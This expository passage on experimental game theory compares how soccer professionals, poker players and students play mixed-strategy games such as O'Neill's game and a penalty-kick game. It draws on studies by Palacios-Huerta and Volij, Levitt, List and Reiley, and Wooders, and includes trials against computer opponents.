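In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional soccer players and students play O'Neill's game and a card version of a penalty kick in a laboratory. The professionals played very close to equilibrium in both games, and the students did not. In O'Neill's game, the professionals chose the four cards 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4% of the time, compared with equilibrium frequencies of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%.

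In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) repeated the exercise with students, bridge and poker professionals, and 32 people, nearly all players, from three American soccer teams. None of the groups came close to minimax play. In a two-by-two game where both players should choose red two-thirds of the time, students chose it 61% of the time and poker players 56%. More than half of the students and more than half of the poker players failed the test of frequencies at the 5% level. Bluffing well requires randomising, and the poker players reported playing poker 25 hours a week on average, but they did no better than the students.

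In O'Neill's game, 63% of the soccer players in one role and 25% in the other played at least one card at a rate more than ten percentage points away from the frequency in their security strategy. If players drew their cards independently at the security strategy's frequencies, about 15% would be that far off over the 75 rounds that each role lasted. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's experiment, only 5% of the professionals were that far off.

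The two experiments differed in ways that might matter. Levitt and colleagues' soccer players played against teammates in a locker room, with no screen to hide their cards, and changed roles halfway through. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's professionals were Spanish and played 200 rounds in a single role, and each pair included a goalkeeper. Levitt and colleagues don't know which difference was responsible. Their explanation is that skill at randomising didn't transfer to an unfamiliar task. When they asked 12 of the soccer players whether the game reminded them of any other, none mentioned penalty kicks.

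Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, questioned Palacios-Huerta and Volij's result after re-examining their data. Professionals who used an action too much in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too little in the second, and the spread of frequencies across professionals was far from what independent draws would produce. The students were closer to the theory on both points.

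The professionals' frequencies may have been too accurate. If players drew independently in the penalty-kick game, about one in seven would still be more than five percentage points from the target after 200 rounds. Levitt and colleagues report that none of the soccer players strayed that far. A player who kept count and corrected past errors would produce such a record, but an opponent who noticed the corrections could exploit them.

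### Playing safe or exploiting a weak opponent

People might avoid their security strategies because they expect the opponent to play badly. Levitt and colleagues tested this by having 34 poker players play both games against a computer.

Twenty-one poker players faced a program that started with the minimax strategy and then gradually began to exploit any patterns it detected. The instructions warned them that it would take advantage of deviations from correct play. This gave the players a clear reason to use a security strategy, but they didn't. Believing that their opponents are weak therefore can't be the only reason people depart from minimax play.

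The departures lowered the players' win rates very little. Everyone played both roles, so the security strategy would have won half of the rounds on average. The poker players won 49.6% of the rounds in the two-by-two game and 48.5% in O'Neill's game. A player who loses only one or two extra rounds in a hundred gets little feedback that anything is wrong.

The other 13 faced a program that chose every action equally often, whatever happened. A security strategy would again have won half of the rounds against it, but a player who recognised the program's weakness could have done much better with pure strategies.

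| Game | Security strategy | Poker players | Best reply to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill's game | 50% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Two-by-two game | 50% | 50.9% | 75% |

In O'Neill's game, 12 of the 13 players beat the program, and as a group they captured more than half of the available gain. In the two-by-two game, where the possible gain was twice as large, only 8 of the 13 beat it, and as a group they captured almost none of that gain.
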